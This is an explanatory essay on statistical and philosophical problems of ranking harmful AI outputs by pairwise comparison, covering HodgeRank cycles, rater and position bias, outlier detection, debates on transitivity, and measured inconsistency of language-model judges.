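The cyclic share measures how badly a single set of scores fits the averaged judgments. It does not measure how much raters disagree, and it can be high or low at any level of disagreement. A red team that wants to report disagreement should calculate it from the votes on each pair. A split vote shows disagreement between raters only if different raters cast the votes, because a single judge who votes repeatedly on the same pair can also give different answers.

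### Telling the causes apart

The most direct test is to decompose each rater's judgments separately. This would show a consistent order for each of Condorcet's raters, but not for the judge that repeats a cycle. Researchers have used an older check, the transitivity satisfaction rate, to find careless raters. It is the share of a rater's triples that contain no cycle, and it requires each rater to compare every pair.

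Few raters compare all three pairs in many triples. In *Robust Statistical Ranking*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014) analysed an online study in which 186 people made 23,097 comparisons of image quality. The study had 15 sets of 16 images, with 1,800 pairs and 8,400 triples in total. If the pairs were spread at random, a typical person would have compared all three pairs in only about three triples. A red team that wants to check individual raters for cycles should therefore give each of them all three pairs from some triples.

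Having raters judge the same pair more than once distinguishes firm opinions from wavering ones. If a large group splits evenly among Condorcet's three orders, two different raters give the same verdict on a pair 56% of the time, but each rater repeats their own verdict every time. If all the raters wavered, and each gave the circular verdict with probability 2/3, they would match both each other and their own earlier verdicts 56% of the time. The repeats should be far enough apart that raters do not answer from memory.

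Swapping the order of the outputs reveals position bias. If a rater always picks the output on the left, and the screen shows A to the left of B, B to the left of C and C to the left of A, the votes form a perfect circle. Showing each pair in both orders cancels these votes. To measure the bias, let y_ij be +1 if the rater picks i when i is on the left and −1 otherwise, and define y_ji in the same way with j on the left. The bias is

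b_ij = (y_ij + y_ji) / 2

A rater who picks the same output both times gets zero, and one who picks the left side both times gets 1.

Comparing groups of raters can show where a disagreement lies. In the scam email example, fraud investigators might rank the outputs ABC, privacy lawyers BCA and doctors CAB. The combined votes would then form a cycle even though each group's votes were consistent. A red team should choose the groups before looking at the votes, because sorting raters by their answers can make almost any groups look consistent.

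### A deviation and a position bias for each rater

Mixed-effects HodgeRank does several of these checks in one model. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*, write rater r's judgment of outputs i and j as

Y_ijr = (s_i + δ_ir) − (s_j + δ_jr) + γ_r + ε_ijr

Here s_i is output i's common score, δ_ir is rater r's deviation from that score, γ_r is the rater's position bias and ε_ijr is noise. The model assumes that most raters have no deviation or bias. The fitting program starts with only the common scores and gradually adds deviations and biases, beginning with the raters for whom the evidence is strongest. It stops when the model best predicts votes held back from the fit.

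Xu and colleagues tested the model on 14,011 comparisons in which 94 volunteers judged which of two photographed people was older. They fitted it to 70% of the comparisons and predicted the rest, repeating this 20 times. The average prediction error was 0.446, compared with 0.572 for ordinary HodgeRank. The raters therefore differed in ways that a single set of scores could not capture.

A rater who deviates from the common ranking may be right. The common ranking placed a 46-year-old as older than a 51-year-old, but one volunteer whose ranking differed greatly from it ordered the two correctly. Another volunteer's ranking was nearly the reverse of the common one, which looks more like sabotage or a misread instruction. Position bias was easier to interpret. One volunteer clicked the left side all 63 times. In a separate study of image quality, several people always clicked left, and Xu and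 colleagues found that the website selected the left button by default.

Their description of cycles as the sum of personal rankings, position bias and noise doesn't quite match their equation. If every rater compares every pair, the personal scores average out to a single set of scores, which can't contain a cycle. With Condorcet's three raters, the deviations would capture each person's order, but every rater would have a leftover of 1/3 on each link of the cycle, so the model would treat the cycle itself as noise. If the screen always showed A left of B, B left of C and C left of A, the model could treat the cycle as position bias instead.

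This happens because the model fits votes of +1 and −1 as if they were distances. In *From Social to Individuals*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) offer a version that uses the Bradley–Terry curve, in which a large enough gap between a rater's personal scores fully explains a firm vote. They applied it to the MovieLens film ratings, giving each of 21 occupations its own deviation from the common preference. Farmers, tradesmen and artists deviated most, while homemakers and writers were among those who deviated least.

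The Bradley–Terry version mispredicted 32.8% of the held-out film comparisons, compared with 43.6% for HodgeRank. The version that treats votes as distances got 33.2% wrong, so most of the improvement did not come from switching to the Bradley–Terry curve.

These models need many votes from each rater. In a survey that asked 340 people which of two universities was more attractive, the 2016 model identified only seven people with distinct personal rankings. Others also seemed to deviate but had cast too few votes to confirm it. A red team with 20 votes per rater would do better to estimate deviations for a few groups than for every individual.

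### Finding outlying judgments

A different approach assumes that a few bad judgments cause most of the inconsistency. Xu and colleagues add a term e_ijr, which is zero for most votes and large for outliers:

Y_ijr = s_i − s_j + e_ijr + ε_ijr

They choose the scores and outliers to minimize

½ Σ (Y_ijr − (s_i − s_j) − e_ijr)² + λ Σ |e_ijr|

The second sum is a penalty that keeps most of the outlier terms at zero. As λ falls, more votes become outliers, and the earlier a vote does so, the more suspicious it is. The scores can fit any gradient, so finding outliers means explaining the cyclic part with as few votes as possible. The cyclic part here includes u, because the method works with individual votes.

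To test this, Xu and colleagues simulated 1,000 votes on 16 items with a true order and reversed some of the votes at random. When they reversed 5% of the votes, the method ranked a reversed vote as more suspicious than a genuine one 99.9% of the time. This fell to 90% when they reversed 40% of the votes, and at 50% the method did no better than guessing. The test favors the method, because votes reversed at random do not follow any ranking of their own.

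In real data, raters may have reasons for votes that look like outliers. In the image-quality study, seven people preferred a version of a picture with blocky distortion in the background, and four preferred a blurred version. After the method removed the most suspicious 5% of votes, the blurred version ranked higher, as the minority had judged. Xu and colleagues then asked 20 more people to judge the pair carefully in a laboratory, and 80% preferred the blurred version. They suggest that people who looked mainly at the foreground noticed the blur, while those who looked at the whole picture noticed the blocks. If so, the raters disagreed because they used different criteria, not because they were careless.

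This result favours the method, but the method could easily fail on harm comparisons. It flags votes that contradict the fitted ranking, so if one nurse among ten raters recognizes a fatal dose in an answer that looks harmless, the nurse's votes are the most likely to be removed. Removing outliers also lowers the cyclic component almost automatically, so a small cyclic share afterwards is not evidence that the scores have improved. It is better to review flagged votes than to remove them.

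The method also fails when no small set of votes causes the cycle. With Condorcet's raters, all the scores are zero and all nine votes differ from what the scores predict by the same amount, so none stands out.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE*, developed faster methods for detecting outliers. One alternates between fitting the scores and treating the K votes that fit them worst as outliers. Given an estimate of the number of outliers, the new methods ran up to about 90 times faster than the earlier one, with similar results. They also proved that the alternating method correctly identifies the outliers under certain conditions. For ten items compared once per pair, those conditions can hold with at most one outlier among the 45 votes. The method may still work with more, but this isn't guaranteed.

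### Attributes that explain a cycle

Cycles can also come from the items themselves. The Bayesian model of Okahara and colleagues estimates how much of the cyclic component known attributes explain. It gives the log-odds that i beats j as

M_ij = (s_i − s_j) + c_ij + β · x_ij

The term c_ij is a cyclic flow, x_ij lists known attributes of the pair, and β contains their estimated effects. The model constrains the scores and the cyclic flow to be perpendicular to the attributes, so the scores and flow account only for what the attributes leave unexplained. It also shrinks the cyclic flow towards zero unless the data support it.

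The attributes must describe the pair of outputs, because a property of each output alone, such as its length, enters the comparison as the difference between two numbers. That difference is a gradient and cannot explain a cycle. For harm, a useful attribute might record that one output is a scam and the other an invasion of privacy.

Okahara and colleagues applied the model to 10,693 fights among ten canaries, recorded in 1936 and 1937. The attributes were sex and whether the two birds were mates. Males generally beat females, with an estimated effect of 1.77 in log-odds, or an 85% chance of winning. Between mates, a second effect of −1.94 more than cancelled this advantage, so the female was slightly favoured.

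The cyclic component made up 43% of the squared size of the flow. The two attributes explained 82% of the gradient component and 34% of the cyclic one. They cover only one of the cyclic component's 36 dimensions, so arbitrary attributes would have explained about 3% of it on average. In one cycle, a female beat her mate, her mate beat another male, and that male beat her. The study had no raters, so the cycles cannot come from disagreement between raters.

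In simulations with ten items and 20 comparisons per pair, the model's 95% intervals contained the true log-odds 92% of the time, compared with 36% for an ordinary Bayesian Bradley–Terry model. Okahara and colleagues generated these data from their own model and included large cycles, so the comparison favours their model.

The model has no terms for individual raters, and its attributes must stay the same every time a pair is compared. It therefore cannot correct for position bias, which depends on the order of the outputs. A red team could show each pair equally often in both orders and fit the model separately to each group of raters. If attributes such as the type of harm explained much of the cyclic component within every group, disagreement between the groups would be an unlikely cause of the cycles.

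## Whether harm severity is a single quantity

A cycle may remain even after a red team has allowed for noise, position bias and disagreement between raters. One possible reason is that severity is not a single quantity. Giving each output one severity number assumes three things about harm:

- Comparability: of any two outputs, either one is more harmful or they are equally harmful.
- Transitivity: if A is more harmful than B, and B is more harmful than C, then A is more harmful than C.
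- Additivity: gaps in harm add up, which is the additive consistency that Bradley–Terry scores need.

Comparability and transitivity are enough to rank outputs, as long as transitivity also holds for ties. For the distances between scores to be meaningful, additivity must hold too, and it is the only one of the three conditions that the 90/90/60 case breaks. A circle, in which A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A, is more serious because it breaks transitivity, so the outputs can't be ranked.

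### One judge with several criteria

Suppose a judge scores three outputs from 1 to 3 on three criteria.

| Output | Usefulness to a wrongdoer | Number of people affected | Vulnerability of the victims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

If the judge picks whichever output scores higher on most criteria, X beats Y on usefulness and vulnerability, Y beats Z on usefulness and numbers, and Z beats X on numbers and vulnerability. A single judge can thus produce the same cycle that pooled votes can. A judge who adds up the scores gets a three-way tie instead.

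Counting one criterion double breaks the tie, but the order depends on which criterion is doubled. Doubling usefulness gives the order X, Y, Z. Doubling the number of people affected gives Y, Z, X, and doubling vulnerability gives Z, X, Y. Each choice produces consistent scores, and nothing in the table justifies preferring one over the others.

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, considered this kind of majority rule, in which one person's criteria take the place of voters. A utility, like a severity score, is a single number for each option. May used experimental evidence and theory to argue that utilities often fail to describe people's economic preferences, even roughly.

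Muñoz points out in *Sources of Transitivity* that the rule ignores the size of the gaps. If X's usefulness rose from 3 to 1,000, the judge would still call Z more harmful than X. Muñoz finds the rule implausible as a principle of value, and it is no more plausible for harm. A circle produced by this rule therefore reveals more about how the judge decides than about harm.

### Criteria that change with the pair

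A judge can also rank outputs in a circle by using different criteria for different pairs, especially when the outputs answer different prompts. Suppose P is a convincing scam message written for one person, Q is a crude scam message that would suit thousands of people, and R is a false health claim written for a few hundred patients. P and Q answer the same prompt, so the judge asks which is more convincing and calls P worse. R answers a different prompt, so the judge compares it with each scam by the number of people at risk, and calls Q worse than R and R worse than P. These judgments form a circle, although either criterion would have given a consistent order if the judge had used it for all three pairs.

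A fixed rule can have the same effect. Muñoz discusses an invented comparison, "more ertnog than". The taller of two objects is more ertnog if their heights differ by at least two inches; otherwise, the heavier one is. Take three objects with heights of 11, 12 and 13 inches and weights of 5, 4 and 3 pounds. The 11-inch object is more ertnog than the 12-inch one, and the 12-inch one is more ertnog than the 13-inch one, because the heavier object wins in both cases. But the 13-inch object is more ertnog than the 11-inch one because it is two inches taller. Someone judging harm might similarly go by the number of victims when the numbers are far apart, and by usefulness to a wrongdoer when the numbers are close.

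Muñoz concludes that transitivity is certain only if each item keeps the same value in every comparison and that value works like a single number. X, Y and Z meet the first condition because their scores stay the same throughout, but each has three scores rather than one.

### Broome: transitivity as a matter of logic

These examples show that a judge's verdicts can form a cycle. Philosophers disagree about whether the facts about which things are better or worse could also form one.

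Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, states without proof that transitivity is a principle of logic for every comparative, from "redder than" to "better than". If "more harmful than" is the comparative of "harmful", it must then be transitive. One reply is that the made-up phrase "more ertnog than" sounds like a comparative, yet A can be more ertnog than B, B more ertnog than C, and C more ertnog than A. Broome could answer that this is not a real comparative, since there is no property of being ertnog that objects have to different degrees.

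Broome accepts that some pairs may have no definite answer. It may be indeterminate whether Salisbury Cathedral is more impressive than Stonehenge, because impressiveness depends on size, place in the landscape and technical achievement, and nothing settles their exact weights. Similarly, a stalking guide may be worse than a scam that reaches one person and less bad than a scam that reaches a million, with no definite answer for scams in between.

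Broome argues that such a middle zone must be either entirely vague or perfectly sharp at its edges. The argument relies on what Broome calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that the guide is worse than the scam, but not false that the scam is worse than the guide, then the scam is worse. A zone where neither is worse therefore cannot have blurred edges. They would have to fall at an exact number of victims, which is hard to believe, so vagueness is the more natural explanation.

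The main reply is that the collapsing principle has exceptions. In a later chapter of a book edited by Andersson and Herlitz, Broome accepts a counterexample from the philosopher Luke Elson. When choosing a holiday destination, Elson prefers any large country to any country that is not large, and has no other preference about size. France is borderline large, and Ireland is definitely not large. Ireland is therefore definitely not the better destination, but it is unclear whether France is better. The collapsing principle implies that France is definitely better, and therefore definitely large, although it is only borderline. Broome still thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases.

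### Temkin and Rachels: the case against transitivity

Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, presents three claims that cannot all be true:

1. A pain is worse if it is slightly milder but lasts several times as long.
2. Two years of torture are worse than one extra mosquito bite a month, however long the life.
3. "Worse than" is transitive.

A series of pains can lead from the torture to the mosquito bites, with each pain slightly milder than the one before and several times as long. Claim 1 implies that each pain is worse than the one before. Claim 3 then implies that the bites are worse than the torture, which contradicts claim 2. Temkin has put the first two claims to thousands of people and estimates that more than 95% accept each. He used to conclude that transitivity fails, but now says only that at least one of the three claims must be rejected.

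Rachels (1998) rejects transitivity, arguing that pains of enormously different intensity differ in kind. Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* quotes an example from Rachels in which a series of pains runs from one year of agony to 10^50 years of mild pain. Temkin suggests that which factors matter may depend on the pains being compared. For example, duration could decide between two similar pains but count for little between torture and a mosquito bite.

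The main reply is that these intuitions are mistaken. *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example* attributes them partly to similarity-based decision-making, a mental shortcut in which people ignore a feature that is nearly the same in both options. Neighbouring pains feel almost equally intense, so people compare them by duration. Over many steps, the small differences in intensity they ignore add up to the difference between torture and a mosquito bite.

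The same argument applies to harmful outputs. Suppose the first of 21 outputs would help someone torture one person, and each later output would help hurt twice as many people slightly less badly, until the last would mildly annoy about a million. Raters who compare only neighbours might call each output worse than the one before. These comparisons form no cycles, so the cyclic share is zero, and the output that causes mild annoyance gets the highest severity score.

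If each neighbouring gap is 1 and raters also compare the two ends directly, putting the torture above the annoyance by 3, the cyclic share rises to 87%. With equal weights, HodgeRank now scores the torture highest and the annoyance lowest, reversing all 20 earlier verdicts. Yet many people would find each of the 21 judgments reasonable.

Temkin also points out that people often choose among several options by comparing two at a time and dropping the loser, which makes sense only if transitivity holds. If a red team looked for its worst output this way, and its judge decided each comparison by the majority of criteria, the output ranked worst among X, Y and Z would be whichever one was left out of the first comparison.

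### Chang: outputs on a par

In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) questions the definition of comparability given above, which assumes that if two things are comparable, the first is better, the second is better, or they are equally good. Chang proposes a fourth possibility, that they are "on a par".

The case against treating severity as a single quantity begins with what Chang calls the small-improvement argument. Suppose a phone-tracking guide is neither more nor less harmful than a scam email, and someone then makes the scam slightly more harmful by adding a useful detail. If the guide and the original scam were equally harmful, the revised scam would be more harmful than the guide. So if the revised scam is not more harmful than the guide, the guide and the original scam were not equally harmful.

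One objection is that the guide and the scam have a definite order, but people don't know what it is. Chang answers with a choice between coffee and tea. A person can know that neither tastes better to them, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still would not taste better than the coffee. Raters don't have this authority about harm to other people. They are more like the committee in another of Chang's examples, whose members study two philosophers' work at length and conclude that neither shows more talent. Chang takes their conclusion as some evidence that neither is better, though it is weaker evidence than a person's judgment about what tastes better to them.

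The small-improvement argument leaves open whether the two things can be compared at all. To show that they can, Chang imagines a series of artists, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to a hopeless sculptor called Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang assumes that one small change in a single respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable. Applying this at each step back up the series, Chang concludes that Mozart is also comparable with Michelangelo, even if neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. Chang limits the assumption to cases where strengths in one respect can balance weaknesses in another.

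Chang's argument resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet repeating this eventually leaves a single grain, which is not a heap. Chang replies that comparability, unlike being a heap, does not seem to come in degrees. *Heaps and Chains* (Elson 2014) argues that this defence fails and that Chang's argument exploits vagueness in "comparable with".

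Parity also offers an answer to Temkin and Rachels. Chang develops this answer for similar arguments about value in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*. If two neighbouring pains in the series are on a par, the milder, longer one is not worse than the one before it, and the argument fails at that step.

### How each view explains a persistent residual

Suppose careful raters judge the same outputs repeatedly and their comparisons still contain a large cyclic component. On Broome's view, a cycle of definite verdicts must contain a mistake, or the raters must have meant different things by "harmful" in different comparisons. There may still be a true ranking, possibly with indeterminate pairs. On the view that Rachels defends and Temkin takes seriously, every verdict in the cycle could be correct, in which case there is no true severity score.

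Parity doesn't produce a circle by itself, because when two outputs are on a par, neither is worse. But when raters have to pick one, they may pick arbitrarily. Arbitrary picks should split nearly evenly over many votes, so parity cannot explain a circle of large, stable majorities unless some habit also leads raters to pick the same way each time.

However, evenly split comparisons can leave a cyclic residual even when the majority judgments don't form a cycle. Suppose 95% of raters call the revised scam worse than the original, but they split evenly when comparing either version with the phone-tracking guide. The log-odds are 2.94, 0 and 0, and the cyclic share is one-third. The share would be the same for any size of majority on the two scams, as long as the other two comparisons were even. HodgeRank places the guide exactly halfway between the two scams, although the raters as a group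 judged it neither worse than the original nor less bad than the revised version.

This pattern is evidence that the guide and the original scam are not equally harmful, but it doesn't show whether the cause is parity or vagueness, since either would explain the even splits. Divided opinion could also produce them, if half the raters firmly considered invasions of privacy worse than fraud. A persistent circle wouldn't show whether Broome or Rachels is right either, because careful people can share the same mental shortcut.

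### Measuring several kinds of harm

A red team can avoid some of these problems by scoring each kind of harm separately. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) tested 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language-model judges scored each reply from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information.

The separate scores showed differences that a total would hide. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar overall risk scores on their worst 5% of prompts, at 3.78 and 3.87. Unreliable information contributed 33% of the total for Claude and 18% for Gemini, while bias contributed 26% for Claude and 35% for Gemini. A developer trying to fix the worst failures would need this breakdown.

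But SHARP still combines the four scores into one number to compare models. If h is the score for one kind of harm, the total for a reply is

−Σ ln(1 − h), summed over the four kinds

A reply that scores 0.9 for bias and 0 for everything else gets a total of 2.30, while one that scores 0.44 in all four categories gets 2.32. The formula therefore rates the two replies as almost equally harmful, which some people would dispute. Like the L0 to L6 scale for agents, it fixes the trade-offs between categories in advance, so its totals can never rank replies in a circle, even if people comparing the same replies would.

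Abhishek and colleagues recommend sorting models into risk tiers instead of ranking them individually, because only 80% of model pairs differed clearly in worst-case risk. The tiers account for uncertainty from the choice of prompts, but not for disagreement about how to weigh the four harms. The study also did not check the judges against human raters, and a model can get a low score by refusing to answer.

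MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses more categories, rating real incidents on 13 kinds of harm, each with five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. Ten of the categories come from a CSET taxonomy, and the tracker adds psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A language-model pipeline assigns the levels from reports in a public database. MIT says the pipeline agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

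Separate category ratings show which of two incidents is worse overall only if one is at least as severe in every category and more severe in at least one. X, Y and Z could not be ranked this way. An incident can fall into several categories, so adding up the category counts would count some incidents more than once. Because the scale rates one incident at a time, it misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

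Even this cautious way of comparing profiles can produce a circular ranking if some ratings are missing. Muñoz gives an example about the welfare of people who exist in some possible worlds but not others, and the same can happen with harm ratings.

| Output | Financial harm | Privacy harm | Health harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4 | 2 | Not rated |
| E | 2 | Not rated | 4 |
| F | Not rated | 4 | 2 |

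If a red team compares each pair only on the category in which both outputs have ratings, D is worse than E, E is worse than F, and F is worse than D. MIT's scale avoids this cycle by counting an incident with no reported harm of a given type as Negligible. When each missing rating in the table is replaced with the lowest level, no output is worse than another in every category, so all three are unranked. But a Negligible rating can then mean either that the harm was trivial or that nobody reported it.

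## How often language-model judges contradict themselves

In published tests, language-model judges broke transitivity on 0% to 29% of triples. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted as a violation and in how similar the compared items were. Most of the tests used general tasks, such as deciding which of two answers follows an instruction better, and most of the judges were old or small.

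### Circles and near-ties

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used stored answers from 20 models to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. The judges were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which date from 2023 and are long outdated. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, twice per order. Xu and colleagues averaged the probabilities that the judge gave to each answer and treated an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

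On four sets of three models, GPT-4-Turbo was non-transitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of the instructions and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21% to 23%. These figures include violations that involve ties, such as A beating B while both tie with C. Even a perfectly consistent judge can produce such a violation. If it prefers A to C 51.5% of the time and C to B 51.5% of the time, additive consistency requires it to prefer A to B 53% of the time. Only the last figure is outside the tie band, so the triple counts as a violation even though one set of scores fits all three preferences exactly.

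Without the tie band, the rates fell to 0.25–2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.25–2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. They fell more for GPT-3.5-Turbo because most of its preferences were close to even after averaging over both orders.

Newer small judges show the same pattern. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.4 mini and nano, compare 200 school texts by how easy they were to understand and 200 student essays by quality. They counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed when they swapped the order. Every judge had a full-circle rate of 0.0% on both tasks, but 3.6% to 29.3% of triples broke transitivity, mostly because of ties.

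Two other studies counted only full cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Structuring license permissiveness from pairwise comparisons* (2026) had three fairly recent models judge which of two licences was more permissive. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions.

| Judge | Items compared | Full circles | Circles and tie violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Answers to instructions | 0.25–2.9% | 4.0–8.5% |
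| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Answers to instructions | 0.25–2.0% | 21–23% |
| Six small models | School texts and essays | 0.0% | 3.6–29.3% |
| GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.5 | Licences | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o | Long answers | 4.7% | – |
| Llama 4 | Long answers | 12.2% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 | Long answers | 15.3% | – |
| Coin flips | Anything | 25% | – |

The rows can't be used to rank the judges, because the tasks differ in difficulty. A judge can compare licences by checking their terms, but two long answers to the same question may be almost equally good, which makes them harder to compare.

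### Position bias

Xu and colleagues found a lot of position bias in GPT-4-Turbo when it compared answers from three models of similar strength. Swapping the order of two answers changed its verdict about 40% of the time, and all three pairwise verdicts were stable on only 217 of the 805 instructions. The verdicts were non-transitive on one of those 217 instructions, compared with 67 of the other 588. GPT-3.5-Turbo was less stable, with at least one unstable verdict on more than 96% of instructions.

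Position bias probably causes some of these violations, but the comparison overstates its effect. When answers are close, a judge is more sensitive to their order and also more likely to produce circles by chance, so position bias and circles would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over both orders, it had 17% to 44% fewer non-transitive instructions than with one randomly chosen order. The reduction was smallest for the three closest models. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased the number, because strong preferences in opposite directions cancelled out and became ties.

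The direction of the bias can also change with the task. When GPT-5.4 mini gave inconsistent verdicts, it chose the first text 97% of the time on the school texts and the second text 97% of the time on the essays. A red team therefore can't measure a judge's bias on one task and use the result to correct its verdicts on another.

Inconsistent verdicts on a pair still provide some information, because the judge may strongly prefer one output in one order and only weakly prefer the other when the order is reversed. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, which could choose either output or declare a tie. The judge matched human preferences 56.7% of the time when they took the most likely verdict from each order and then combined the two, and 73.1% of the time when they averaged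 the probabilities from both orders before taking the most likely verdict.

A low rate of circular triples does not rule out position bias. If a program always shows the lower-numbered output first, a judge that always picks the first output will rank the outputs in numerical order and produce no circular triples. If the program randomizes the order, the same judge's verdicts will be random, and on average a quarter of the triples will be circular.

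### Close pairs and stronger judges

Circles are most common among similar items, as any model with noise would predict. Without the tie band, GPT-4-Turbo was non-transitive on 0.25% of instructions when the three models were far apart in strength and on 2.9% when they were close. GPT-5.4 mini kept its verdict after a swap for 66% of the closest quarter of school-text pairs and 96% of the furthest quarter.

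Brocai and Becker argue that overall inconsistency is therefore a poor way to choose a judge. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reversed verdict on a close pair is only slightly less likely than the expected one, so it has little effect on the ranking, while a reversal on a distant pair is much stronger evidence of a real error. In their simulations, all the judges agreed with human verdicts 60% of the time, but those whose errors fell mostly on distant pairs produced much worse rankings.

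In tests of real language models, a judge that often contradicted itself still ranked texts almost as well as a more consistent one. Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs of school texts and broke transitivity on 27% of triples, while GPT-5.4 nano broke it on only 11%. Yet their rankings correlated almost equally well with the teachers' ranking, at 0.68 for Gemma and 0.69 for GPT-5.4 nano. Across the 12 combinations of judge and task, ranking accuracy correlated at 0.90 with stability on distant pairs but only 0.25 with stability on close ones.

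This is reassuring if a red team wants to separate severe outputs from mild ones, but less so if it wants to identify the most harmful of its five worst outputs, because that depends on comparing outputs of similar severity.

The evidence that stronger judges are more transitive is mixed. When Xu and colleagues counted ties, GPT-3.5-Turbo was far less transitive than GPT-4-Turbo, but without the tie band the two were about equally transitive. In Brocai and Becker's tests, larger models were usually more transitive than smaller ones from the same family. On the essays, for example, Gemma 3 4B broke transitivity on 29% of triples and Gemma 3 12B on 6%. But GPT-4o, released in 2024, had far fewer circles on long answers than the newer Gemini 2.5. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so their rates are at best a rough guide for current judges.

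### Reasoning before the verdict

Asking a judge to reason before it answers can make it less transitive. Xu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4-Turbo on the three models of similar strength. The number of instructions on which all three verdicts stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped rose from 217 to 301, so the judge became less sensitive to order. But the number of non-transitive instructions rose from 68 to 153. Ties do not fully explain the increase, since the count without the tie band also rose, from 23 to 47.

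A likely explanation is that reasoning makes the judge more certain of each verdict. Wang and colleagues measured how widely GPT-4o spread its probability between two answers. On one benchmark, the average standard deviation was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. If a judge is almost certain of A in one order and almost certain of B in the other, averaging the two orders gives each answer close to 50%, so a tiny difference decides the winner. Xu and colleagues' counts fit this explanation, because all but one of the 153 non-transitive instructions had at least one verdict that changed with the order.

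Reasoning can also improve accuracy, though not for every judge. In Wang and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's agreement with human preferences from 68.6% to 74.2% of pairs, and Mistral 7B's from 59.1% to 63.9%. GPT-4o's agreement fell from 90.5% to 88.6%, although it rose slightly on a second benchmark. A red team can't assume that the prompting method that makes a judge more accurate also makes its preferences more transitive. These judges wrote only a brief explanation when prompted, whereas many newer models reason at length by default.

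When Xu and colleagues gave the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, a checklist of criteria for each instruction, the number of non-transitive instructions fell only from 68 to 64. They suspect that the checklists, which GPT-4-Turbo had written itself, were too coarse to capture small differences.

### From single questions to whole models

Averaging a judge's verdicts over many questions mostly eliminates the circles seen on individual questions. Xu and colleagues found no circle among the 20 models across all 805 instructions, but one appeared when they used a single call per pair in a random order. Qwen 1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen 1.5 72B.

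The ranking was unstable even without circles. AlpacaEval normally ranks models by how often they beat one fixed baseline model. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank with every baseline. On average, any two of the rankings put 61% of the models in the same position.

Small departures from additive consistency are enough to change models' ranks when the baseline changes. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also the judge, tied with GPT-4o at 50%, but it beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o. The two models are therefore level when GPT-4o is the baseline, but GPT-4-Turbo is ahead when Claude 3 Opus is. The cyclic share for these three models is only 0.8%. Some of the changes in rank could also be sampling noise between models with nearly equal win rates.

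Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores removes the dependence on a baseline. It also brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, which is based on people's votes. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, a measure of their agreement, rose from 81.4% to 85.4%, or from 95.0% to 96.4% with an adjustment for the judge's preference for long answers.

This modest gain may come as much from the extra data as from the treatment of intransitivity, since 20 models form 190 pairs and a single baseline uses only 19. Adjusting for length made a bigger difference, adding 11 to 14 percentage points. A judge can prefer longer answers without producing any circles, so a check for circles could have missed the larger problem.

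Averaging over only a few questions leaves many circles. In *Close and Sort*, Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) built 3,600 profiles from scores that ten language-model judges had given to 63 systems from 2023 and 2024. Each profile combined one judge's scores for seven similar systems on five questions. The majority verdicts contained a circle in 1,249 profiles, or 35%.

The judges scored each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score won, so a judge's results for a single question could not form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A). The cycles arose from adding up wins across questions, just as Condorcet's paradox arises from adding up votes across raters.

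The 35% figure also sounds worse than it is, because seven systems form 35 triples and a profile is counted if even one of them is circular. Coin flips would produce at least one circular triple in 99.8% of profiles. A report on circular judgments should therefore state whether its rate refers to triples or to whole sets of outputs.

### Few circles and repeatable rankings

Pokharel and colleagues measured both circles and changes in ranking between runs, because a judge can have one problem without the other. A judge that shuffled the items at random at the start of each run, and answered every comparison according to that order, would avoid circles but give a different ranking each time. Another judge could repeat the same circles in every run and so always produce the same ranking.

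Pokharel and colleagues used three small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all much less capable than current ones. They asked the models which of two homeless households was more likely to need help again within two years, or which of two emergency patients should be seen first. They asked about a random 40% of the pairs, then repeated the whole procedure with a new random sample.

The table gives the percentage of circular triples, calculated from the reported coefficients of consistency. The number in brackets is Kendall's tau, which measures how closely the two runs' rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

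| Cases | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 8B) | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 561 homeless young people | 2.1% (0.923) | 3.7% (0.887) | 4.0% (0.925) |
| 698 homeless families | 3.4% (0.880) | 4.6% (0.885) | 5.2% (0.930) |
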